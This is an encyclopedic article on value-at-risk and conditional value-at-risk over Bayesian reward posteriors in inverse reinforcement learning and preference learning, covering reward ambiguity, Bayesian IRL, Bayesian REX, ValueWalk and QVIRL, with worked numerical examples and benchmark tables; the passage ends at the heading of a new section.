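# Conditional value-at-risk and high-confidence performance bounds under Bayesian reward uncertainty

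## The problem of an uncertain reward and two measures of the lower tail

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is a risk measure from finance that gives the average result over a fixed share of the worst cases. Since 2017, a line of work in machine learning has applied it and an older, related measure, value-at-risk (VaR), to agents that learn their goals from people. Such an agent sees some demonstrations or expressed preferences, which many different goals could usually explain. These methods keep a probability distribution over the candidate goals instead of choosing one. The distribution can be used to calculate how badly a given way of acting might turn out, to put a high-confidence bound on that, or to look for a way of acting that still does tolerably if the true goal is one of the less favorable candidates.

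### Rewards, policies and learning from people

Most of this work models the agent's task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. It also has a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or to each action in each state. A policy π is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from one run of the policy, usually with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where t starts at 0 and the discount factor γ is below 1. The return can vary between runs because the environment and the policy may both involve chance, so a policy is usually scored by its expected return, the average over all the runs it might produce. The symbol ρ(π, r) denotes the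 expected return of policy π under reward function r. An optimal policy for r maximizes ρ(π, r).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, someone writes down the reward r and the agent searches for a good policy. For tasks such as driving a car or lifting a patient out of bed, nobody knows how to write down an r that covers everything that matters, so reward learning tries to recover one from data. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) calls this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) when the data are demonstrations, and preference-based reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, when the data are comparisons between trajectories (recorded sequences of states and actions).

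A robot that only copies a demonstrator's actions has no guidance in states the demonstrator never visited. A reward function also assigns values to those states, and the agent can use it to plan. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (BROIL; Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) presents this as the appeal of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). This reliance on the reward is also a problem, because demonstrations constrain the reward least in those states.

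### Why many rewards fit the same data

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls IRL ill-posed because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the simplest case, a reward gives every action in every state the same value. Every policy is then optimal, so any demonstration is consistent with that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) adds constraints to exclude such degenerate rewards, but many others may remain. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number also does not change the optimal policies. In *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2017) remove this ambiguity in scale by fixing the overall size of the reward's weights, but they note that infinitely many rewards can still share an optimal policy.

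A less obvious family comes from potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward for moving from state s to state s′ by action a:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The added terms cancel in pairs along a trajectory, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which does not depend on the actions taken. So r and r′ rank policies identically, even though their values in individual states may be very different. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the corresponding theorem for a demonstrator who favours better actions but does not always take the best one. Under this theorem, the demonstrator's behaviour determines the reward only up to a potential of this kind, however rich the data.

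Preferences also don't fully determine the reward. Under a common model, a rater compares two clips by adding up the rewards in each. Adding a constant to the reward of every step changes the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the preference between them doesn't change. But *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that the constant can change which policies are optimal in a task that can end early. A large bonus per step favors policies that prolong the task, while a large penalty favors ending it quickly, even by failing if necessary.

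More data does not generally remove this ambiguity. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out what stays ambiguous with infinite data from many kinds of sources. The data that comes closest to identifying a unique reward is from a rater who repeatedly compares all possible trajectory fragments and whose mistakes follow exactly the assumed formula, with more errors on close calls than on easy ones. The error rates then show how much better one fragment is than another, which determines the reward for every transition that can happen. A rater who never errs reveals less, because perfect choices show only the order of the fragments and not the size of the gaps between them. No real set of ratings comes close to meeting the conditions for either kind of rater.

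Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because candidate rewards with the same optimal policies are equally good for choosing a policy. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the data sources they study leave only this harmless kind, provided the data are unlimited and the environment stays the same. Error-free comparisons are the notable exception. Real agents, however, learn from a handful of examples. If every demonstration took place on a dry road, two rewards that assign the same values to everything in the demonstrations may assign very different values to driving on ice, and so favor different actions when the road freezes. The agent then needs a rule for handling risk.

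### The average, the worst case and the lower tail

Each candidate reward function is a reward hypothesis, and the probability distribution over hypotheses given the data, obtained by Bayesian inference, is the reward posterior. Brown and colleagues motivate their method with the examples of an autonomous car that detects an object it has never seen before in the road ahead and a domestic robot that comes upon an unfamiliar floor pattern while vacuuming. Neither machine has the data to determine whether the unfamiliar thing matters. The car should treat the object as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. The robot can mostly carry on, because a mistake would do little harm.

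The most common approach would treat both machines alike. It takes the mean of the posterior, or the single most probable reward (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, reward), and optimises it as if it were the true reward. Because expected return is linear in the reward, the best policy for the mean reward also has the best average performance across the posterior. But this approach does not account for how a policy's performance varies across the posterior.

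A small gridworld in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the point with numbers. The learner knows the reward of every tile almost exactly, except for one tile on the short way to the goal, for which its prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. After inference, a planner that uses the mean reward values the step onto the unknown tile at 8.0 and the step around it at 5.2, so it cuts through. Subtract two posterior standard deviations from the mean instead, and the value of cutting through drops to 2.7. The agent goes around. (The standard deviation is a blunt instrument for this, since it penalises the chance that the tile is wonderful as much as the chance that it is terrible.)

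At the other extreme, the agent can guard against the worst reward that fits the data. Lazzati and Metelli have recently argued for this. They observe that most existing methods in effect pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set (all the rewards compatible with the feedback) and don't estimate the loss if the pick is wrong. They propose choosing the policy whose largest loss over the feasible set is smallest. That largest loss is a guaranteed bound, and its size shows whether the feedback was informative enough for the task. They use the worst case because their setting has a set of rewards but no probabilities over it.

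A worst-case approach ignores probabilities even when they are available. Brown and Niekum object that a worst-case bound can rest on an adversarial reward that is extremely unlikely given the demonstrations, which makes the bound too loose to be useful. The approach can also make a robot too cautious. Brown and colleagues mention one that completely avoids a patch of red flooring because it could conceivably be lava.

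The lower tail falls between these two. For a tail level α between 0 and 1, it covers the worst 1−α share of posterior probability, so α = 0.95 gives the least favourable 5%. Hypotheses that are both bad and reasonably probable then dominate the assessment, while a disastrous hypothesis with negligible probability has little weight. The drawback is that the assessment depends on the posterior. If the posterior gives the dangerous reward almost no probability, that reward will have little effect on the tail, whereas a worst-case method accounts for it as long as it is in the set of rewards considered.

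### Value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk

Let X be a policy's expected return when the reward is a random draw from the posterior. The policy stays fixed and only the reward hypothesis varies. In the convention of Brown and colleagues, where low values are bad,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

In words, VaR is the highest performance level that the policy reaches or exceeds with posterior probability at least α. CVaR is the average performance within the worst 1−α share. When X has a continuous distribution, one can write it as the mean of everything at or below VaR:

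$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[X]].$$

Finance usually defines VaR and CVaR for losses, where high values are bad. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines VaR as the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with the given probability, and CVaR as the mean loss beyond that amount. CVaR is therefore greater than or equal to VaR for losses, but less than or equal to it for returns.

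Suppose there are ten equally likely reward hypotheses. Policy A has expected returns of 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 8, 7, 7, 2 and −20 under them, and policy B has an expected return of 4 under all ten. At α = 0.8, the lower tail is the worst 20% of outcomes, or two of the ten hypotheses.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.8 | 4 |
| VaR at α = 0.8 | 7 | 4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.8 | −9 | 4 |
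| Worst case | −20 | 4 |

Policy A returns 7 or more under eight of the ten hypotheses, so its VaR is 7. Its two worst returns are 2 and −20, which average to a CVaR of −9. The mean and VaR both rank A above B, but CVaR ranks B higher. VaR depends only on where the tail begins, so if the −20 were −200, A's VaR would still be 7, while its CVaR would fall to −99. Acerbi and Tasche (2001) argue in *Expected Shortfall* that it is strange to ask for the smallest loss in the worst cases, as VaR does, when the natural quantity to want is the average loss in those cases. However, VaR's insensitivity to the tail is an advantage if the −20 comes from a freak sample or a badly scaled reward, because the error then distorts CVaR but not VaR.

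CVaR and the worst case rank the policies the same way in this table, but the two rankings can differ. A policy C that returned 12 under nine of the hypotheses and 3 under the tenth would have a lower worst case than B, 3 against 4, but a higher CVaR, at 7.5. At α = 0 CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. With ten equally likely hypotheses, it already equals the worst case at α = 0.9, because the tail then holds a single reward.

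The conditional-mean formula for CVaR goes wrong on samples like these. Policy A has a VaR of 7, and four of its returns are at or below 7: the two 7s, the 2 and the −20. Their average is −1, which is nowhere near −9. The formula has averaged over the worst 40% when it should have averaged over the worst 20%. Since inference normally delivers the reward posterior as a finite collection of samples, this is the ordinary case. The remedy is a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev, here turned round for returns:

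$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma}\left(\sigma - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\sigma - X)_+]}{1-\alpha}\right),$$

where $(y)_+$ equals y if y is positive and 0 otherwise.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) shows where the expression σ − E[(σ−X)₊]/(1−α) comes from. Suppose that X is continuous and set σ equal to VaR. The mean of the tail is σ minus the average shortfall below σ among the tail cases. That average is E[(σ−X)₊] divided by 1−α, the probability of the tail. Raising σ by a small step increases the first term by the step and the penalty by the step times P(X < σ)/(1−α). The expression therefore rises while less than 1−α of the probability lies below σ and falls once more does. Its maximum is at the edge of the tail, so maximizing over σ does not require knowing VaR beforehand.

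For policy A at α = 0.8, the penalty is five times the expected shortfall. At σ = 7 the shortfalls are 5 and 27, which average 3.2 over the ten hypotheses, so the expression equals 7 − 16 = −9. At σ = 2 only the return of −20 falls short, by 22, and the expression equals 2 − 11 = −9. It equals −10 at σ = 8 and −20 at σ = −20. The maximum is −9, which is the correct CVaR. Because the expression is piecewise linear with breakpoints at the sampled returns, Javed and colleagues need only try those returns as values of σ. The formula also works when the tail includes only part of a hypothesis's probability. At α = 0.85 the tail includes all of the probability on −20 and half of the probability on 2, so CVaR is about −12.7.

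The expression is flat from σ = 2 to σ = 7. Exactly 20% of the probability lies at or below 2, so any number in that range can serve as the 20% quantile. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2002) distinguishes the lower quantile (here 2) from the upper one (here 7) and follows the convention of using the upper. With the lower quantile, policy A would have a VaR of 2 and would rank below B. Moving α from 0.80 to 0.81 has the same effect, dropping A's VaR from 7 to 2, while its CVaR falls only from −9 to about −9.6. This is a weakness of VaR, since with a small posterior sample its ranking of policies can depend on the choice of quantile or the rounding of α.

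### Coherence

A more basic complaint about VaR is that it is not coherent. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have, and calls a measure with all four coherent. For a measure that increases with risk, the properties are roughly as follows: a prospect that can never come out below zero has no positive risk; doubling the stakes doubles the risk; adding a sure gain lowers the risk by the amount of the gain; and the risk of two prospects held together is at most the sum of their separate risks. VaR lacks the last property, known as subadditivity.

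VaR can penalize hedging, as another example with ten equally likely hypotheses shows. Policy D returns −10 under the first two hypotheses and 0 under the other eight. Policy E returns −10 under the third and fourth and 0 under the rest. At α = 0.8, both have a VaR of 0 because each returns 0 with probability 0.8. A mixed policy hedges between them by tossing a fair coin at the start to choose D or E. Its expected return is −5 under four hypotheses and 0 under six, so it reaches 0 with probability only 0.6, and its VaR is −5, which is worse than that of either policy alone. CVaR gives the opposite ranking, since it is −10 for both D and E and −5 for the mixture.

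This matters for an agent unsure of its reward, because hedging between hypotheses is most of what we want from a cautious policy. It also affects computation. VaR can have many local maxima, and Brown and colleagues cite a proof that finding the best policy for VaR in an MDP with uncertain rewards is NP-hard, which means no known method solves it efficiently in general. Maximising CVaR in a finite MDP, however, reduces to a linear program.

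Whether CVaR is coherent depends on how it is defined. Acerbi and Tasche point out that the conditional mean, the version that produced −1 above, can break subadditivity when the distribution is not continuous. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed continuity in their original derivation. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended the theory to discrete and sampled distributions and found CVaR coherent there too. In their 2002 paper, Acerbi and Tasche proved that the optimisation formula and the average over the worst share of outcomes give the same number for any distribution with a finite average loss.

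### Ignorance of the reward and chance in the world

The randomness in X comes entirely from not knowing the reward. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more demonstrations or comparisons could reduce it. The chance that a wheel slips on a wet floor is aleatoric, because it would remain even if the agent knew the reward perfectly. BROIL and related methods score each reward hypothesis by the policy's expected return under it, so they average over aleatoric randomness before measuring the tail.

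A high CVaR over reward hypotheses therefore protects against having misunderstood the task, but not against bad luck in individual runs. Policy B has an expected return of 4 under all ten hypotheses, so its CVaR over hypotheses is 4. Yet whatever the true reward, the policy might earn 10 on nine runs out of ten and −50 on the tenth. Its CVaR over individual runs, at the same α, would then be −20.

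Much of the earlier work on risk in reinforcement learning treats the reward as known and focuses on aleatoric risk, which comes from randomness in what happens when a policy is run. Risk-sensitive versions of IRL also exist, but Brown and colleagues say that these assume a risk-averse demonstrator and try to match the demonstrator's attitude to aleatoric risk, and that it is not obvious how to adapt them to uncertainty about the reward.

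An experiment in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) separates the two kinds of risk. An agent plans a route across a grid from a fixed dataset in which ordinary cells are well sampled and a hazardous cell appears only k times. The unknown is the chance of a crash rather than the reward function, but the same reasoning applies. One agent estimates the crash probability from the data and minimises tail risk as if the estimate were exact. Another applies the same tail criterion to a credal set, a set of probability distributions compatible with the data. The credal agent avoids the short route before it has any record of a crash, because it does not know the crash probability, and keeps avoiding it once that probability is known, because the risk is then real and measured. The agent with the single estimate is equally risk-averse, yet it is unsafe when k is small,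 and only then.

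## Building a distribution over rewards from demonstrations or preferences

To measure risk over reward hypotheses, one first needs the hypotheses, usually some hundreds or thousands of rewards sampled from the reward posterior. Bayes' theorem defines what to sample from:

$$P(R\mid D)\propto P(D\mid R)\,P(R).$$

The prior P(R) is a distribution over rewards that the designer chooses before seeing the data D. The likelihood P(D | R) is the probability of those data if R were the true reward. Calculating the likelihood usually requires solving a planning problem when the data are demonstrations, but only adding up the rewards along each trajectory when the data are preferences between recorded trajectories. This difference largely determines how large a task each kind of inference can handle.

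### Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), set out the procedure for demonstrations. The learner knows how the environment responds to actions but not the reward. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. In the form that later papers use, the demonstrator chooses action a with probability

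$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q^*_R(s,b)}},$$

and the likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all the recorded choices. The rationality parameter β expresses how far the learner trusts the demonstrator. At β = 0 the choices are random and carry no information, while at a very large β the demonstrator almost never errs.

Suppose the demonstrator goes left instead of right, once. Under hypothesis R₁, left is better by 1, and under R₂ it is worse by 1. With β = 1, the choice has probability 0.73 under R₁ and 0.27 under R₂, so observing it multiplies the odds on R₁ by 2.7. With β = 3, the same choice multiplies the odds by 20. Three such choices at β = 1 would also multiply them by 20, so raising β has much the same effect here as claiming to have more data.

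The posterior rarely has a formula one can write down, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability:

1. Start from a random reward R and find its optimal policy.
2. Propose a nearby reward R′, for instance by changing the reward of one state by a small step.
3. Find the optimal action values for R′, and from them its likelihood. Multiply by its prior probability.
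4. If the result is higher than for R, move to R′. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two, and otherwise stay at R.
5. Record the current reward and go back to step 2.

Step 4 uses only ratios, so the unknown constant in Bayes' theorem cancels. Step 3 requires solving the planning problem for every proposal. PolicyWalk, Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, reduces this work. For a fixed policy, the action values are a linear function of the reward, so PolicyWalk first evaluates the current policy under R′. If no action in any state beats the policy's own choice, the policy is still optimal and its values can be used in the likelihood. Otherwise, PolicyWalk replans from the old policy, which usually takes just a few steps. This is fine for a grid of a hundred cells but doesn't help with a video game, where evaluating even one policy takes substantial computation.

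Ramachandran and Amir also proved that with a uniform prior the walk gets close to the posterior in O(N²) steps for N states. The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink like 1/N. They argue that this loses no generality, because one can scale the mean reward back up without changing its optimal policies. But β multiplies the rewards in the likelihood, so shrinking the rewards at a fixed β means assuming a less reliable demonstrator as the number of states grows. The posterior is then fairly flat and so easy to sample. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how quickly the walk samples the sharply peaked posteriors that good demonstrations produce.

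They plan for the mean of the sampled rewards rather than the most likely (MAP) reward, because the posterior typically has several peaks and the highest may not be representative. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their policies had clearly lower policy loss than those of an earlier IRL algorithm that returned a single reward.

### Bayesian reward extrapolation

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, got rid of the planning step by changing the data. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation (Bayesian REX), starts from m recorded trajectories and a set of preferences between pairs of them. The trajectories may be poor, and the ranking need not be complete. The likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

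$$P(\mathcal P\mid R)=\prod_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}+e^{\beta R(\tau_j)}}.$$

Each pair (i, j) records a preference for trajectory τⱼ over τᵢ, and R(τ) is the sum of the rewards along τ. The formula has the same form as the one for demonstrations, but it uses the total rewards of recorded trajectories instead of optimal action values, so the sampler doesn't have to compute an optimal policy or access the environment.

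For a game played from pixels, the reward function has to be a neural network. If a proposal can change any weight, every frame of every trajectory must go through the network again. With m trajectories of T steps, N proposals and |R| operations per pass, the total computation is O(mTN|R|).

Bayesian REX avoids this by training the network beforehand, freezing everything below the last layer and sampling only the weights w of that layer. If φ(s) stands for the k numbers that the frozen part produces for state s, the reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), and

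$$R(\tau)=\sum_{s\in\tau}w^\top\phi(s)=w^\top\Phi_\tau,\qquad \Phi_\tau=\sum_{s\in\tau}\phi(s).$$

The feature total Φ_τ does not depend on w, so it can be computed once for each trajectory and stored, which takes mT|R| operations. Each proposal then needs only m dot products of length-k vectors, or mk multiplications. The total computation falls to O(mT|R| + mkN), and the mT|R| term no longer grows with the number of samples N.

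In the Atari experiments, m was 12 and k was 64. If each demonstration had 1,000 steps, 100,000 proposals would take 1.2 billion passes through the network without caching. With caching, they take 12,000 passes and about 77 million multiplications, which is a small amount of work for a modern processor. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, without using its GPU, from the 66 preferences that 12 ranked demonstrations provide. With the older method, a single sample took more than ten hours because it required training a reinforcement learning agent on a GPU. The five minutes don't include training the features or the final policy (50 million frames of play per game), but Bayesian REX does each of these only once, not for every sample. The same linearity also means that scoring a policy under every sampled reward takes little compute, and the performance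 bounds are based on these scores.

### What pre-training adds

Freezing the features limits the uncertainty the posterior can represent. If φ carries no information about bricks in Breakout, no choice of w can reward breaking them. Training φ on the rankings alone could overfit, because twelve demonstrations provide little data. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), an earlier workshop version of the method, listed several other training tasks as alternatives to ranking. The 2020 version combines them with the ranking task.

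These four tasks are all self-supervised, meaning that the recordings supply the correct answers. Predicting the action between two successive states makes the features track whatever the player controls. Predicting the next state from the current state and action makes them also capture short-term changes in the rest of the scene. Estimating how many steps separate two states of the same recording requires some measure of long-term progress. Reconstructing the screen image from the features makes the network less likely to discard any part of the scene. Every task except image reconstruction gets only a single layer on top of the features, which encourages a representation that a linear reward can use.

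The ablation experiments suggest that performance still depends mostly on the rankings. The self-supervised tasks alone led to scores of at most 180 on Beam Rider and 0 on Enduro. Adding them to the ranking objective raised the score of the better of the two resulting policies (one for the mean reward, one for the MAP reward) from 4,276 to 5,870 on Beam Rider and from 675 to 735 on Seaquest. It barely changed the score on Enduro and lowered it from 1,482 to 1,119 on Space Invaders. The extra tasks still seem useful for guarding against bad features.

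### Which data suit which procedure

Bayesian IRL is still feasible in small gridworlds, so Brown and colleagues compared the two methods there. They used 100 random 6×6 grids with four reward features and planned for the posterior mean. The table gives the average policy loss, where lower is better.

| Data | Method | 2 demos | 5 | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian IRL | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
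| Optimal demonstrations | Bayesian REX | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Ranked random trajectories | Bayesian IRL | 3.512 | 3.319 | 2.791 | 3.158 |
| Ranked random trajectories | Bayesian REX | 1.796 | 0.393 | 0.026 | 0.006 |

Optimal demonstrations come without a ranking, so Bayesian REX was given one by generating random trajectories and labelling them as worse. With a few demonstrations it did nearly as well as Bayesian IRL, but then it stopped improving. Bayesian IRL failed completely on random trajectories because it assumes that every trajectory it is given is near-optimal, and adding more bad examples doesn't correct that. A variant of Bayesian IRL that accepts "good" and "bad" labels reached a loss of 0.843 at best with 20 trajectories, compared with 0.006 for Bayesian REX.

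Bayesian IRL is the better choice with a handful of near-optimal demonstrations and a fast planner, while Bayesian REX is better with ranked trajectories of mixed quality or without a planner. However, the rankings in this experiment came from the true reward and contained no mistakes, which makes the preference method look better than it would with imperfect rankings.

The Atari rankings also came from the true game scores, although the learner never saw the scores. The table shows the average score of policies trained on the posterior mean reward and on the MAP reward. T-REX, the earlier method that Bayesian REX extends, uses the same 12 ranked demonstrations but returns only one reward.

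| Game | Best demonstration | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Every policy in the table beat the best demonstration. Bayesian REX scored higher than T-REX on three games and lower on Enduro and Seaquest. The differences on Seaquest and Space Invaders are too small to mean much. Bayesian REX lost by 13 points on Seaquest, where single-run scores have a standard deviation of 42, and led by 86 points on Space Invaders, where the standard deviation is 483. The other three games were two clear wins and a clear loss on Enduro, which is a decent result for a method designed mainly to supply uncertainty estimates.

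The Enduro row also compares the mean and MAP rewards from the same posterior: the mean policy scored 488 and the MAP policy 135. (Two tables in the paper's appendix reverse these columns, but separate evaluations in the same appendix, with 497 for the mean policy and 134 for the MAP policy, support the order given here.) The MAP reward did slightly better on Beam Rider and Breakout, so the case for using the mean is that it avoids the occasional bad MAP reward.

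### Ensembles, dropout and Laplace approximations

Sampling only the last layer is a compromise because it treats the features as known. Several other methods use less computation and avoid the Markov chain. An ensemble trains a few complete networks from different starting points and treats each one as a sample. This replaces the posterior with a few best guesses but lets the features vary between them. Dropout switches off a random subset of weights and treats each pattern as a sample. A Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the MAP reward, with a width that depends on how sharply the posterior falls off there. A Gaussian has a single symmetric peak, so it is a poor approximation if the posterior is lopsided or has several peaks.

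The appendix to the Bayesian REX paper reports results for an ensemble of five T-REX networks and a dropout version, but not for a Laplace approximation. The ensemble roughly matched Bayesian REX on Beam Rider and Space Invaders. It scored 254 on Breakout and 282 on Enduro, well below the mean-reward policies, and 0 on Seaquest. Dropout had the highest score of any method on Beam Rider, 7,243, but scored only 53 on Breakout and 0 on Seaquest.

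Their lower tails were also less reliable. On Beam Rider, the ensemble gave a policy that scores 2,665 a lower 5th-percentile return than one that scores 454. On Breakout, dropout gave its highest 5th-percentile return to a policy that never releases the ball. Part of this may be an artefact of how Brown and colleagues computed these percentiles. They used individual runs, which mixes chance in the game with uncertainty about the reward, whereas Bayesian REX averages over runs first. Brown and colleagues also point out a more basic defect in dropout, which is that its spread does not shrink to zero as the data grow, so it does not necessarily measure epistemic uncertainty.

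Many methods still use a posterior over linear weights on learned or chosen features. In robotics, *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) updates this posterior after each choice the user makes, and *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses posterior samples to find the comparison whose answer should reveal the most about the weights. For language models, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) treats the last-layer weights of a reward model as random.

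### Starting from the action values

Inference from demonstrations has become much faster since 2020, thanks to a change of direction. Getting from a reward to its optimal action values requires planning. Getting from the action values back to the reward takes one line:

$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs the Markov chain over action values. Each proposed set of action values gives the likelihood directly, and the equation above gives the reward at which to evaluate the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. The algorithm, ValueWalk, can also compute the gradient of the posterior, which it uses to make long moves that still have a good chance of acceptance, a technique known as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

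Successive samples from a chain are correlated, so Bajgar and colleagues measure speed in seconds per effective sample, the time needed to gain as much information as one independent draw. On a grid of 9 states, PolicyWalk took 0.86 seconds and ValueWalk took 0.20. On a grid of 144 states, PolicyWalk took 246 seconds and ValueWalk took 0.77. A version of PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 18 seconds, so ValueWalk's speed comes both from using gradients and from sampling values instead of rewards.

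One of their examples shows why it is useful to keep whole sampled reward functions rather than only a range for each state. The demonstrator walks to an exit that ends the task. The exit may have a high reward, or it may have a slightly negative reward that is still better than staying among worse states. In the samples, the exit's reward is negative only when other rewards are also negative. Separate ranges for each state would lose this connection and allow combinations that the demonstrations rule out.

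ValueWalk also works in continuous state spaces, but slowly. On three standard control tasks it took between 2 and 19 hours, while another method, AVRIL (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021), took one to five minutes. AVRIL uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. It starts with a convenient family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters to fit the data while staying close to the prior. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives this trade-off between fit and closeness to the prior from Bayes' rule, then replaces the likelihood with its own measure of fit.

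AVRIL is fast because it keeps a distribution over rewards but only one estimate of the action values. The rewards have to agree with that estimate, so their distribution is too narrow. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with a variational method, whose uncertainty estimates were too unreliable for choosing the next demonstration, and returns to MCMC.

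*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (QVIRL), from August 2026, combines variational inference with ValueWalk's reversal. A neural network produces a mean and a standard deviation for each optimal action value, and an embedding that determines how strongly any two values are correlated. The correlations are essential because raising all the action values in a state by the same amount doesn't change the demonstrator's choices, so the demonstrations leave the values' shared level uncertain. QVIRL then derives the distribution over rewards from the equation above. The maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian, so QVIRL takes the actions two at a time and replaces each intermediate maximum with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance.

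In 100 random 8×8 gridworlds, QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with 89% for ValueWalk and 52% for AVRIL. This is good evidence that the approximations do little harm when the model is right. The learner used the same β and reward distribution that generated the problems, so the result doesn't show whether the intervals are calibrated when the model is wrong.

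QVIRL's posterior is less accurate in the tail than in the middle. The same experiment scores policies under ValueWalk's samples, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best policy for the true reward. At α = 0.9, a policy that maximises CVaR on those samples reaches a CVaR of 62, compared with 50 for one that maximises CVaR on QVIRL's posterior. The gap in true return is smaller for policies that maximise average performance, at 75 with ValueWalk and 71 with QVIRL. A variational posterior is therefore likely to be least accurate in the tail, which risk calculations depend on most.

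QVIRL was also the first Bayesian method to learn from demonstrations using raw pixels. Bayesian REX had already learned from pixels, but it used rankings and frozen features. Given 20 expert demonstrations, QVIRL scored 19.7 on Pong and 701 on Space Invaders, close to the 20.0 and 740 scored by IQ-Learn, a strong method that gives no reward posterior. QVIRL also predicted the expert's held-out actions far better than IQ-Learn did. However, there are no MCMC samples to compare with at this scale, and predicting actions well doesn't show that the posterior has the right spread of rewards.

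### Checks on a reward posterior

These checks apply before any risk calculation:

- Look at what the features respond to. In Enduro, some of Bayesian REX's features rise when the agent passes a car, which is what the game rewards. In Space Invaders, images reconstructed from the features show the enemy ships but seem to omit the player's own ship. That may be a fault of the reconstruction only, but it deserves a closer look.

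- Work out what the prior excludes. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a prior concentrated near zero when most states hardly matter, and one with peaks at both extremes for tasks with a few goals. Bayesian REX rules out any reward under which the worst demonstration has a negative return. Since its weight vectors have a fixed length, this removes exactly half of them before the first comparison, and in a game without a time limit it may favour rewards for merely surviving. QVIRL's Atari prior compares screen images with hand-set weights for each game.

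- Choose β together with the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves the likelihood unchanged, so a value of β means nothing until one has normalised the reward weights. Brown and colleagues used 1 for Atari and 50 for their gridworlds. If in doubt, guess low: QVIRL generally did better with a β slightly below the true value than with one above it. A single β may not be enough, and *Asking Smarter Questions* sets a separate one for each query.

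- Count the samples in the tail. At α = 0.95, a thousand independent samples leave 50 to average over, while 50 samples leave two or three. Fifty is the number that *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* generally keeps after thinning its chain. That may do for picking the next demonstration, but it is far too few for a CVaR at this level.

- Find out whether the chain has converged. The usual test runs several chains from different starting points and compares the variation between them with the variation within them. The resulting statistic, R̂, should be close to 1, and Bajgar and colleagues reached 1.01 or less on every reward in their small grid. Brown and colleagues list fast convergence among the assumptions behind their bounds, and their settings show why it matters. Their chains ran for 200,000 steps, of which 9,750 samples remain after they discard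 the first 5,000 steps and keep every twentieth one after that. A typical proposal moves the 64 weights by a distance of only about 0.04, so a random walk needs some 600 steps to travel a distance of 1, the length of the weight vector. If the posterior is broad, the whole run may be worth only about 300 independent samples, with 15 of them in the worst 5%. A variational posterior has no chain to test, but one can compare it with MCMC samples on a smaller version of the task.

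## Making returns comparable across sampled rewards

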